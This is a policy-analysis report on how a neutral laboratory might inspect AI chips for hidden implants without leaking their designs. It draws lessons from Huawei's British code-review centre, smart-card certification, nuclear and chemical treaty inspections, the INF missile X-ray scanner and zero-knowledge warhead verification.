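In 2018 the centre had 38 staff, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many of the flaws were basic, such as default passwords and memory errors that an attacker could reach through public connections. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six copies, but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating to 2006. In places, programmers had redefined the "safe" version of a memory function so that it called the unsafe one, which made the reviewers' work much harder.

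The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. The board's reports for 2018 and 2020 describe extensive poor engineering but no deliberate backdoor. That is only weak evidence that none existed, because a deliberate flaw would have been easy to hide among several hundred mistakes.

The reviews made the equipment safer. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed broadband lines, and Huawei rewrote some of the code. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* describes a vulnerability from that year, which Huawei fixed before anyone exploited it. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed everything the centre reported that year, but the HCSEC Oversight Board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's software quality.

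Huawei took the criticism well in public, arguing in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) that finding the defects showed the arrangement was working. The NCSC agreed. But the annual reports also helped Huawei's competitors, who could quote a government on the company's poor engineering. The board considered Huawei's requests to keep commercially sensitive matters out of its reports, as long as it could still report security risks. Even the list of evaluated products was sensitive, and in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister declined to disclose it.

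### Matching the code to the product

Reviewers in Banbury read source code, but the networks ran binaries, the machine-readable files that Huawei's computers in China had built from it. The review was of limited use if the binaries did not correspond to the source code. The plan was to rebuild each product from source in Banbury and compare the result with Huawei's release. The two builds did not have to be identical, but the reviewers had to be able to explain every difference.

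By early 2019, more than eight years after the centre opened, Huawei had supplied four trial products for the check. The centre had managed to build only one of them repeatably, and British phone companies could not install that version because it depended on other software missing from their networks. The machines that built the software contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Some of the tools could produce different output from the same code, and components with the same version number differed. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings.

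The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that nobody could be confident the reviewed code was the code running in British networks. Even a match would not have shown that the code was safe. During 2020 Huawei supplied code that matched the product for eight builds, and it promised that from December it would do the same for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain.

Chip reviewers could use a spot check like the one Britain's NCSC ran on Huawei's software in June 2018. At a meeting in Shanghai, Huawei presented its process for managing software components, with some evidence that its engineers followed it. The NCSC then picked one component, OpenSSL, and had specific searches run on Huawei's live development database. The searches found an unmanageable number of permitted versions, some of them unsupported and known to be vulnerable. A chip inspector could likewise pick a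 block without warning and ask the designer to trace it, on the spot, from the RTL to the files sent to the foundry.

The matching problem is harder for chips in one way. A laboratory can rebuild software, but it cannot manufacture a second AI chip to compare with the first, so it has to image the chip and reconstruct its circuits from the images. But a chip's circuits stay fixed once the foundry has made the masks, whereas Huawei kept releasing new software. A laboratory that matched one chip to its layout would not have to repeat the work until the designer revised the chip.

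### Leaks and conflicts of interest

Neither of these two annual reports mentions a leak of Huawei's code. This offers limited reassurance, because the Ernst & Young audits did not cover physical access to the centre or access to its computers. The auditors were asked to check whether Huawei interfered with the reviewers, not whether the reviewers took anything from the centre.

The flaws were also valuable secrets. Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries in 2013, and the centre reported the equipment's weaknesses to an arm of GCHQ, which spies on foreign communications. This created a conflict of interest. The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a blog post, raises the possibility that the centre's real purpose was to supply GCHQ with these weaknesses, and cites the staff's high security clearances. The blogger has no evidence for the idea, and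 a government might well want such clearances for people who study the weaknesses of its phone networks.

A chip lab that reported to an intelligence service would have the same conflict. A flaw in a chip's root of trust could be more useful to a spy than the design of its arithmetic units, so limiting a review to the root of trust protects the designer's commercial secrets better than it protects the designer's customers. The lab should therefore tell the designer about every flaw at least as soon as it tells anyone else.

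### Sanctions and the British ban

The centre's worst disruption came in 2019, when the United States put Huawei's British company on its Entity List, a blacklist that restricts American exports. The centre was part of that company, and its productivity suffered. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a new company that Huawei still indirectly owned but that was not on the list.

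The NCSC feared that new American rules in May 2020 would leave it and the centre unable to give enough assurance about some products, and that July it advised phone companies to stop buying them. The UK Government's *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* later barred phone companies from using Huawei equipment in 5G networks if they had bought it after 2020. Ministers had already acknowledged that the centre could not deal with every risk on its own, according to Parallel Parliament's *Huawei*.

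Public oversight has since weakened. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that work continued in Banbury, but no annual report was published after 2021. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the government has now ended the board's work and handed oversight to a department.

Huawei let British reviewers inspect its code for a decade, but Britain still barred the company from its 5G networks. A chip company asked to share its RTL design code will reasonably want to know what it gets if the chip passes.

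### Smart card chips

The closest precedent for reviewing a secret chip design is Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, including the chips in bank cards and passports. The chip maker hires a licensed private laboratory, and a national authority supervises the evaluation and issues the certificate. At higher assurance levels, the maker must show evaluators the implementation, which for a chip can mean RTL or layout data. The evaluators compare samples of this material with the design documents, visit the maker's development and production sites, and attack finished chips with lasers and power measurements. The detailed evaluation report stays confidential, while the public gets the certificate, a short report and an edited statement of the security claims.

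Evaluators with such access can still miss flaws. In 2017 researchers discovered that certified chips from the German company Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys, and Estonia had to update hundreds of thousands of identity cards. In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab showed that the cryptographic software on other Infineon chips leaked secret keys through electromagnetic emissions. That flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 top-level evaluations. Both flaws were unintentional, and a deliberate weakness would presumably be harder to find.

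Common Criteria laboratories are known to have missed flaws, but there is no prominent case of one leaking a design. A lab that leaked a customer's secrets would soon lose its business. But the smart card chips they review are much smaller than AI processors, and neither China nor Russia belongs to the arrangement under which countries recognise each other's certificates, so the system provides little evidence about how to keep an American design from Chinese reviewers.

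### Short reports from confidential reviews

The Open Compute Project, an industry group in which data-centre companies share hardware designs, launched its S.A.F.E. programme in 2023. Large customers had each been demanding their own security audit of the same devices, which was expensive and exposed the code to more people. Under S.A.F.E., the vendor hires one approved security company to review the device's firmware (its built-in software) in confidence. After the vendor has had a chance to fix any flaws, the security company publishes a short signed report that identifies the firmware version by its hash and lists the remaining flaws with their severity.

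A customer can compute the hash of the firmware on its own device and check that it matches the one in the report. The hash ties the review to one binary, which the Huawei centre struggled for years to do. The reviewers still have to confirm that the binary was built from the code they read.

Although a physical circuit can't be hashed, a chip designer could publish the hash of its layout file, committing itself to one version of the design without revealing it. If a dispute arose years later, the designer could not substitute an altered file undetected.

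### Demands between rival governments

Russia has required source code reviews before allowing the sale of some foreign security products. Reuters reported in 2017 that Cisco, IBM, SAP and other Western companies had agreed to them. Russia's security services and state-accredited contractors examined the code, usually in secure rooms where they could not copy it. Symantec stopped cooperating because it doubted that one laboratory was independent enough of the government.

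The most controversial review was of ArcSight, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise program that the Pentagon used to detect intrusions. Echelon, a Russian contractor, examined its source code. Echelon's head told Reuters that the company had to report any flaws to the Russian authorities, but only after warning the software's maker. Reuters found no attack that resulted from such a review. Critics replied that a reviewer can remember a weakness without copying any code. In 2018 Congress required Pentagon suppliers to disclose foreign reviews. American data centres run on the same Nvidia chips that a Chinese inspector might examine, so the US government would again worry that an inspector could learn of weaknesses in systems Americans use.

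The H20 dispute seems never to have reached a laboratory. None of the accounts cited earlier describes a test of the chip.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires laboratory tests of some AI chips bound for China, including the H200, if exporters want their licence applications considered case by case. A laboratory in the United States must check every shipment, though it may test a representative sample that it picks itself. It must have its headquarters in the country, be free of Chinese control and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

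The laboratory must confirm that the chip's processing speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed do not exceed the figures in the licence application. A press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the rule sets no security test and does not mention hidden circuits. The measurements reveal almost none of the design. They protect Washington against exporting a faster chip than it approved, but a Chinese buyer learns almost nothing from them about hidden circuits.

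| Arrangement | Who employs the reviewers | What they examine | What others receive | Leak on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei centre | Huawei, with British vetting | Source code and equipment | Flaw reports, and a public annual report until 2021 | None in the two annual reports described above |
| Common Criteria | A laboratory hired by the chip maker | Design documents, RTL or layout, finished chips | A certificate and a short report | No prominent case |
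| S.A.F.E. | A security company hired by the vendor | Firmware | A short list of remaining flaws | No prominent case |
| Russian reviews | The Russian state or its contractors | Software source code | Approval for sale, and perhaps knowledge of flaws | No attack that Reuters could link to a review |
| H20 dispute | No known reviewers | Nvidia's answers | No published findings | No known disclosure of a design |
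| American export tests | An American laboratory paid by fee | Speed and memory figures | A certificate for the exporter and BIS | Very little to leak |

The last column is the least reliable, because some leaks would leave no trace.

### What a neutral chip lab would need

None of these arrangements had to satisfy two rival governments while keeping a leading chip design secret, so a neutral inspection lab would have to combine parts of several of them.

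The choice of host country would depend more on law than on diplomatic reputation. The host would have to promise that its police, courts and intelligence services could not seize the images. Both rivals should exempt the lab from their sanctions by name, and the exemption should survive any later sanctions on the companies it inspects. The Huawei centre had no such protection when Washington blacklisted Huawei. The lab would also need American permission for its microscopes and for the design files.

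Staffing is harder. If the lab copied the Huawei model, Nvidia would employ reviewers whom Beijing had vetted. Giving Nvidia employees access to licensed blocks would be simpler, but Washington would suspect them of working for Beijing, and Beijing would wonder whether Nvidia's pay had compromised them. Engineers from third countries would worry both sides less, especially if each side could veto individual candidates, but there may not be many to choose from. The Huawei centre repeatedly had trouble finding people with the right skills who could pass vetting, and far fewer people know how to image a 5 nm chip than how to audit software.

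The lab's authority and money should come from the agreement itself. The Huawei centre's director managed its budget and staff under a letter from Huawei, which lapsed briefly at the end of 2020 because Huawei was late in issuing a new one. Nobody appears to have exploited the gap. Paying the lab from a joint fund would also avoid the usual commercial arrangement, in which the inspected company chooses and pays its inspector.

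The lab should collect the chips itself. The Huawei centre relied on Huawei for equipment, and in 2020 Huawei was late in filling six of the centre's nine hardware requests. A supplier that chooses which chips to send can send clean ones. Inspectors could instead pick chips at random from working data centres and seal them in front of both sides.

A technician from either side could tamper with the microscopes and computers, by adding a device that copies images or altering the software so that it overlooks an implant. Both sides should inspect the equipment before the lab uses it, and neither should service it alone. The designer will want the lab to destroy the images quickly, since better software may extract more from them later, but the inspecting party will want to keep them in case of a dispute. The lab could keep them encrypted for a fixed period, with a key that works only if both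 sides take part.

A lab can fail by leaking a design or by clearing a chip that contains an implant. States can insure against leaks with a deposit or a waiver of immunity. A missed implant could do almost unlimited damage, and no lab could afford to guarantee against one. The Huawei centre's board never offered such a guarantee, and by 2018 it was offering only "limited assurance". A chip lab should likewise certify only which parts it examined and how well it detects known changes. The sides could measure its detection rate by secretly altering some reference layouts, as Puschner and colleagues did, and counting how many alterations the lab finds.

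Limiting where reviewers can work next might cost less than expected. The board's published terms of reference require secrecy but do not restrict later employment. A chip lab could bar former reviewers from designing competing chips for three years and pay them during that time. Two of the Huawei centre's 39 staff resigned in 2020. At that rate, the lab would be paying about six former employees at any time. The pandemic may have reduced resignations that year, but even if a quarter of the staff left annually, the number would be about 30.

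### Whether joint staffing can replace neutrality

A sceptic will say that no laboratory is neutral between the United States and China. Any host country trades with both, and either can pressure it. The laboratory's best microscopes probably come from American allies, and its engineers may hope to work in one country or the other. The Huawei centre's history supports this view, since American sanctions disrupted the laboratory even though it was in Britain, one of the United States' closest allies.

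The usual way to avoid having to trust a third party is for both sides to staff the laboratory together and watch each other. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates also use staff from many countries. For computing, Harack and colleagues similarly propose a data centre that all the states involved have verified and that runs checks without exposing private data.

Joint staffing prevents cheating better than it prevents leaks. If an American and a Chinese engineer both watch a chip being sealed, opened and photographed, neither side can easily swap it or doctor the pictures. But if the Chinese engineer can also study the pictures, the American design has leaked to the rival. The rivals' staff should therefore guard the chips and the equipment, while third-country analysts or an automated system examine the images. This still requires some trust in the analysts, though less than if they ran the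 laboratory alone.

Joint control also makes deadlock possible. GCHQ could overrule Huawei on the British board, but neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other make the final decision. The inspecting side could object to every chip, or the side being inspected could dismiss every suspicious circuit as dust. They would need to agree in advance on a physical test for disputes, such as photographing the same spot on another chip of the same model. If the circuit was part of the design, it would appear again. If it doesn't appear, someone may still have altered only the first chip, so the lab should also preserve the disputed piece of that chip.

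## How treaty inspectors have protected industrial secrets

International inspectors entered plants full of industrial secrets long before AI chips became valuable. Nuclear inspectors walk through halls of uranium centrifuges, chemical inspectors take samples in working factories, and in 1990 American inspectors began X-raying Soviet missiles. In each case the two sides agreed on what the inspectors needed to see, and the host could hide much of the rest.

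### Why centrifuge designs are secret

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. One centrifuge raises it only slightly, so a plant pipes many together in groups called cascades.

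The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculates that enriching uranium to 3.5 per cent takes 63 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. A centrifuge plant is also easy to hide because it uses about one-fiftieth of the electricity that the older gaseous diffusion method needs. A leaked centrifuge design could therefore help a state build a secret plant for making bomb material, as well as help a competitor.

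In the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Pakistan used them in its bomb programme, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This was the most damaging known leak of centrifuge designs, and it had nothing to do with inspections.

### Access at two hours' notice

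The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian uranium into weapons. When its inspectors first tried to enter Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, the operator refused. A former IAEA negotiator describes this in *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. The inspectors could work outside the plant, but from there they could not rule out that it was diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

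Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany, the United States, Japan and Australia then worked out a common approach with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, through the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The project dates from the early 1980s, though the negotiator recalls working on it in 1985. These states had centrifuge technology of their own to protect, so they had good reason to write rules they could accept when they were the ones being inspected.

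The project settled on "limited frequency unannounced access", which lets inspectors enter the cascade halls at random, but only a few times a year. According to Boyer, the operator must let them in within two hours of a request, and inspectors make four to twelve such visits a year at smaller plants. Two hours is enough to cover sensitive equipment, but probably not to remove illicit pipework and return a cascade to its declared form.

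Inside a uranium enrichment plant's centrifuge hall, inspectors look for undeclared pipes and valves, and for places where someone could feed in or withdraw uranium without reporting it. They do not need to know what a centrifuge's rotor is made of or how its bearings work. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* sorts the activities in a hall into those that inspectors carry out, those they may watch and those that the operator should conceal. Inspectors can follow an agreed route that shows them the necessary pipes and keeps the secret equipment out of view. The operator may hang curtains or covers only where restricting access would not protect the secret well enough.

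The IAEA also tries to receive as little commercially sensitive design information as possible. Sensitive documents that inspectors need to consult can stay at the plant, in a room that the state or the operator controls, under both the state's seal and the IAEA's. The seals assure inspectors that nobody has altered a document since their last visit, and the operator doesn't have to let the IAEA keep a copy in Vienna.

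Inspectors do much of their checking outside the halls. They weigh and sample the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave the plant, and the IAEA aims to verify at least 20 per cent of the flow, chosen at random. A state may draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive step, and inspectors account for the uranium that crosses it. They do not need to see the step because uranium does not vanish, and a shortfall in the accounts means that some has gone missing.

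Since 1996 the inspectors have also taken environmental samples. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. The IAEA wants to detect the production of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but a plant with four visits a year may go three months between visits. Particles stay on surfaces, so a late visit can still expose earlier misuse.

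The IAEA acknowledges that the original approach had weaknesses. An operator might bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to the normal level and take it away, and the accounts for declared uranium would still balance. The agency has since added instruments that measure flow and enrichment inside the pipes, and more short-notice inspections. Fitting such instruments to a finished plant can be difficult and expensive.

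A protocol published by the UK government (2024) restates the IAEA's duty to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". That August, Urenco (2024) announced that its plant at Capenhurst, England, would host a centre for testing verification technology and training the people who use it. Urenco would probably not have offered this if it believed inspections had exposed its designs, but that is only indirect evidence that nothing leaked.

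The closest equivalent for chips is the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, which monitors the data crossing a data centre's boundary and leaves the chips closed. Unlike uranium, though, data can be copied. An implant could leak a stolen key by varying the timing of ordinary messages, and every message in the log would look legitimate.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Many civilian factories make or use chemicals that could also go into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects such factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Losing trade secrets was among American companies' main worries about the treaty, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. Greco's *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, written while negotiators were still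 drafting the treaty, reviewed how IAEA safeguards and earlier arms treaties had handled the problem.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on confidentiality, which has the same legal force as the main articles, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only the information they need, and may not record anything they learn by accident that has no bearing on compliance. The host can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one site can stay locked up there, and the inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

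The host's officials accompany the inspectors. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention expects these escorts to ensure the inspection follows its mandate and to protect the plant's confidential information.

The annex also entitles a state to at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee gets access to confidential information about that state. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a separate ban on unauthorised disclosure has no end date. If a state alleges a breach, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate promptly. The Director-General can discipline the employee and, in serious cases, waive the employee's immunity from prosecution.

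The OPCW is not liable for what its staff disclose. A company that loses a secret would have to recover its losses elsewhere, so the American law that lets companies sue their own government over such leaks is useful. Negotiators of a chip agreement should expect any new inspectorate to want the same exemption from liability, and should decide in advance who will compensate companies for leaks.

### Managed access

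Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, "managed access" means letting inspectors in while limiting what they see. The rules are most detailed for challenge inspections, which one state can demand at any site in another. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms to enter. It may also insist that they test samples only for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. A host that denies full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

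There is little evidence of how well these rules would work in a real confrontation. No state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments have mostly tried the procedure in exercises. Routine visits to chemical plants are common, but they cover declared activities, and the host usually has less to fear from them.

### Instruments that show only listed chemicals

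The impurities in a chemical sample may show which ingredients a company uses and how it combines them. To protect this information, the OPCW's inspectors analyse samples at the site, with an instrument that can hide most of what it measures.

The instrument first separates the sample into its component chemicals. It then breaks each chemical's molecules into charged fragments and weighs them, producing a pattern distinctive to that chemical. Software compares each pattern with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. In its "blinded" mode, the software shows inspectors only the matches, so they would see a banned nerve agent but not the company's new pesticide.

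This works only for chemicals in the library. The convention's lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. An instrument restricted to the lists would have missed it. The problem is much worse for implants, because an attacker can design a new one for every chip, and a library of known implants would catch only reused designs.

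The OPCW's best-known breach of confidentiality occurred in 2019, when someone leaked an internal engineering assessment from its investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Investigators appointed by the Director-General concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors, who had both disagreed with the investigation's findings, had broken confidentiality rules. No comparably prominent case involves a company's trade secrets, though a company might never learn that a leak had helped a competitor.

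A chip lab could face the same kind of leak. An analyst who believes the lab has cleared a chip containing an implant has a strong motive to publish the images, and publishing them would expose the design even if the analyst is wrong. The lab could reduce the temptation by giving both governments a short statement of any analyst's dissent, without the images.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, including the SS-20. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the larger SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. One clear difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07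 metres in the SS-25. American inspectors lived outside the factory gate and were not allowed inside, so they had to detect this 20-centimetre difference through a closed canister.

The United States built a huge X-ray machine, CargoScan, to measure the length of a Soviet missile's second stage. An ordinary X-ray could have revealed much more, perhaps including how Soviet engineers had shaped the solid fuel. The two governments therefore specified the image to the nearest half-centimetre in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. The image covered the cylindrical part of the second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other, but left out a band 1.39 metres wide along the middle of the missile. The inspectors saw only strips at the top and bottom, which showed where the casing began to curve at each end and so gave its length.

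The Soviet side could check this for itself. Its staff marked the railcar to show where the beam should start and stop, and could shield the rest of the missile. They also attached radiation detectors inside and outside the permitted area, and both sides read them after each scan. If the beam had strayed, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviet staff watched, and then scan again.

The treaty came into force in June 1988, but the two sides were still arguing over these arrangements in March 1990, when a missile left the factory before they had agreed that the scanner was ready. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015), written by a former American inspector for the Moscow Times, describes Soviet worries about what the X-rays might do to the fuel and which design details they might reveal. The two sides jointly watched the railcar for about a week. The Soviet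 staff then opened the canister, the inspectors saw three stages where an SS-20 would have had two, and the missile left without a scan. Officials settled the dispute, and scanning began by the end of the month.

The treaty already let inspectors choose a missile eight times a year and have its canister opened, so they had some protection against cheating even while the scanner was out of use.

Harack and colleagues cite the missile inspections of this period as a case where better verification made new agreements possible. The precedent is encouraging, but inspectors using CargoScan had to measure only one length and could ignore nearly everything else about a missile. There is no such single measurement for finding an implant.

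### Why hiding part of a chip can defeat the inspection

The inspectors in all these cases knew what they were looking for, whether it was a highly enriched particle, a listed chemical or a missile stage of the wrong length. But an implant can be any circuit that the approved design does not contain. If the inspected party is the suspected attacker and chooses which part of the chip to cover during inspection, it can put the implant there.

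Random choice, as in managed access, removes that advantage but does not save many secrets. Suppose a laboratory divides the die into 100 squares and images ten of them, which it picks at random after it has received the chip. If it notices everything it images, it has a 10 per cent chance of finding an implant that sits in one square. It could image a fresh random ten on each of 20 chips of the same model. If every chip carries the implant, the chance of finding it rises to:

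1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

By then, however, the laboratory will have imaged about 88 of the 100 squares at least once. The chance of finding the implant equals the share of the layout that the laboratory can expect to see, so the inspected party reveals its layout about as fast as the inspecting party gains assurance.

Inspectors are more likely to find an implant that needs circuitry in several places. If it occupies five separate squares, a random sample of ten squares on a single chip would include at least one of them about 42 per cent of the time. An attacker would therefore keep the implant compact, which may limit what it can do.

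For chips, short notice serves a different purpose, which is to stop the host from swapping a chip for a clean one. The host can't remove a circuit from a finished die, whereas a centrifuge operator might remove an illicit pipe before a visit. Inspectors should therefore announce at the last moment which chips they want, and can then take as long as they like to image them.

### What a chip agreement can borrow

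The storage rules could apply to chip designs almost unchanged. A designer could keep the reference design file in its own building, in a room under two seals, and the laboratory could bring its images there for comparison. The designer would not have to send the file abroad, and the inspecting party could check that nobody had changed it between visits. The inspectors' images would need protection from the designer's staff while they were in the building.

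Negotiators could also specify the microscope image as closely as the two governments specified the X-ray, setting which area and layers the laboratory may image, how sharply, and the highest beam voltage it may use. At Votkinsk the Soviet side could measure the X-ray beam with its own equipment, and a chip designer could monitor the microscope's voltage in the same way. If the limits hid the wiring, however, inspectors could not check whether it had been altered.

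The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* sets out a useful way for the host to check the inspectors' tools. The inspecting side had to bring three radiation detectors, and the host chose one to buy. The host then had 30 days to decide whether to allow that type. A chip designer could likewise choose one of several identical image-processing computers and take it apart. If the inspecting party had bugged all of them, good enough engineers would probably find out. If it had bugged only one of three, it would escape detection two times out of three. The designer would do better to ask for more machines or to examine the others without damaging them.

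The agreement also needs a rule for delays. If CargoScan broke down and the inspectors could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave unscanned, unless the host or circumstances outside anyone's control had caused the fault. Imaging an AI chip takes far longer than X-raying a railcar, and few owners would leave thousands of chips idle for months. They might use the chips for ordinary work in the meantime, while the inspecting party refuses to rely on any records the chips produce.

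Managed access can still work for part of a chip if the host offers another way to settle the inspectors' doubts, as the chemical treaty requires. A designer might cover the computing core but show the inspectors every wire between the core and the root of trust. They could then judge whether an implant in the core could send false commands to the root of trust over those wires. They would learn much less about whether the core computes correctly or leaks data through its power use. Covering the core might be acceptable if the agreement relied only on the root of trust to sign records from a separate monitor, but not if it relied on the core to report its own work.

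## Information barriers for chip images

Covering part of a chip gives an attacker somewhere to put an implant. An information barrier avoids this by letting a machine examine everything while people see only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The chemical inspectors' blinded instrument is a simple example. Researchers have built more elaborate barriers for nuclear warheads, whose designs are at least as sensitive as any chip's.

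### Pass or fail for a warhead

A state that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to convince inspectors that its containers hold warheads. The radiation coming through a container could confirm this, but it could also reveal how the warhead works.

Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for American nuclear weapons, built the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) for this purpose in 2001. It grew out of equipment that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas had used since 1994 to confirm which plutonium core each container held (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). TRIS compares an item with a template, a stored measurement of an item that both sides already accept as genuine.

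Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe how the comparison works. A detector counts gamma rays, and the machine sorts them by energy into 17 groups and subtracts the background radiation. It then calculates a standard statistic called the reduced chi-square:

χ² = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here xᵢ is the new count in group i, tᵢ is the template's count, σᵢ is the expected difference between two genuine items, and n is roughly the number of groups. Two genuine items should score about 1. An item passes if it scores below 4, so differences can be about twice as large as expected. The expected difference allows for slight variation in the plutonium mix of genuine items.

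A welded steel case holds two computers separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer handles the secret measurement, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Once the measurement begins, they exchange only numbered codes, each standing for a fixed message.

The host supplies the machine because protecting the secret takes priority, so the inspectors need ways to check it. They can scan the case for holes in about ten minutes and identify it by the random crystal pattern in its welds. They can also enter a number of their choice, which the machine hashes together with its software. The hash must match the one from an identical machine whose software they know to be correct. Both sides contribute random numbers to the key that signs the template, so neither can work out the key alone and forge a template.

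Sandia has kept improving the design. Hamel, Hammon and colleagues put the two computers in separate cases and turned the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily (*Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, 2024). But Padilla, Siefert and colleagues still regard building a barrier that inspectors can authenticate as the central problem (*Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*).

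Britain and Norway began work on a simpler barrier in 2007. It checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in an object exceeds an agreed threshold. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the two countries had to design the machine without discussing weapon secrets. They tested two prototypes in a mock inspection in June 2009, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). In 2012 they measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and in 2014 they tried an improved version on internationally recognised plutonium samples.

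Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) gives no error rates from these tests. It describes the machine as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection. With a threshold, a cheat also knows exactly what will pass, since any lump of weapons-grade plutonium has the right ratio, whether or not it came from a warhead.

Secrecy about what surrounds the machine can also undermine an information barrier. In a 2010 exercise at a British weapons site, the hosts would not describe how they had built the warhead container, so the Norwegian inspectors couldn't judge how well a radiation detector would work on it. They also worried that the hosts could fool the measurement.

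### Comparing objects without measuring them

An information barrier keeps the secret measurement inside a machine, but a hidden device there could copy it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed never recording the secret. Their protocol is based on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

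Glaser, Barak and Goldston had already explained the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob opens nine pairs to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If the two totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't tell how many of the marbles came from the bags.

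In warhead inspections, the host first sends neutrons through a genuine warhead in private and records how many reach each detector. It then preloads each detector with the difference between that count and a fixed total, so that another genuine warhead will bring every detector to that total. The inspectors see a uniform result and learn nothing about the design from it. The detectors record neutrons as visible bubbles, so they have no electronics to bug.

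A dishonest host could preload some detectors to match a fake warhead, but the inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on which item. With two items, a host who cheats has an even chance of being caught in each round. According to Glaser (2015), the inspectors' confidence is 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

The 2014 results came from simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on real objects, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They sent neutrons through the cubes from one direction into seven preloaded detectors. When the arrangement matched the reference, the bubble counts varied randomly around the expected 1,191.

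Philippe and colleagues then tried four fakes. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing one all produced obvious differences. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. Chance alone would produce a difference that large 1.3 per cent of the time, so they suggest a stricter test or repeated measurements for such small changes.

They also calculated how often a host could cheat successfully. Suppose there are ten items, one of them a reference that the inspectors trust, and a test that misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time. The host's best plan is to present nine fakes with nine matching preloads. It succeeds if the one honest preload happens to go with the reference, or if the test misses the mismatch:

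0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Repeating the test reduces this 19 per cent chance.

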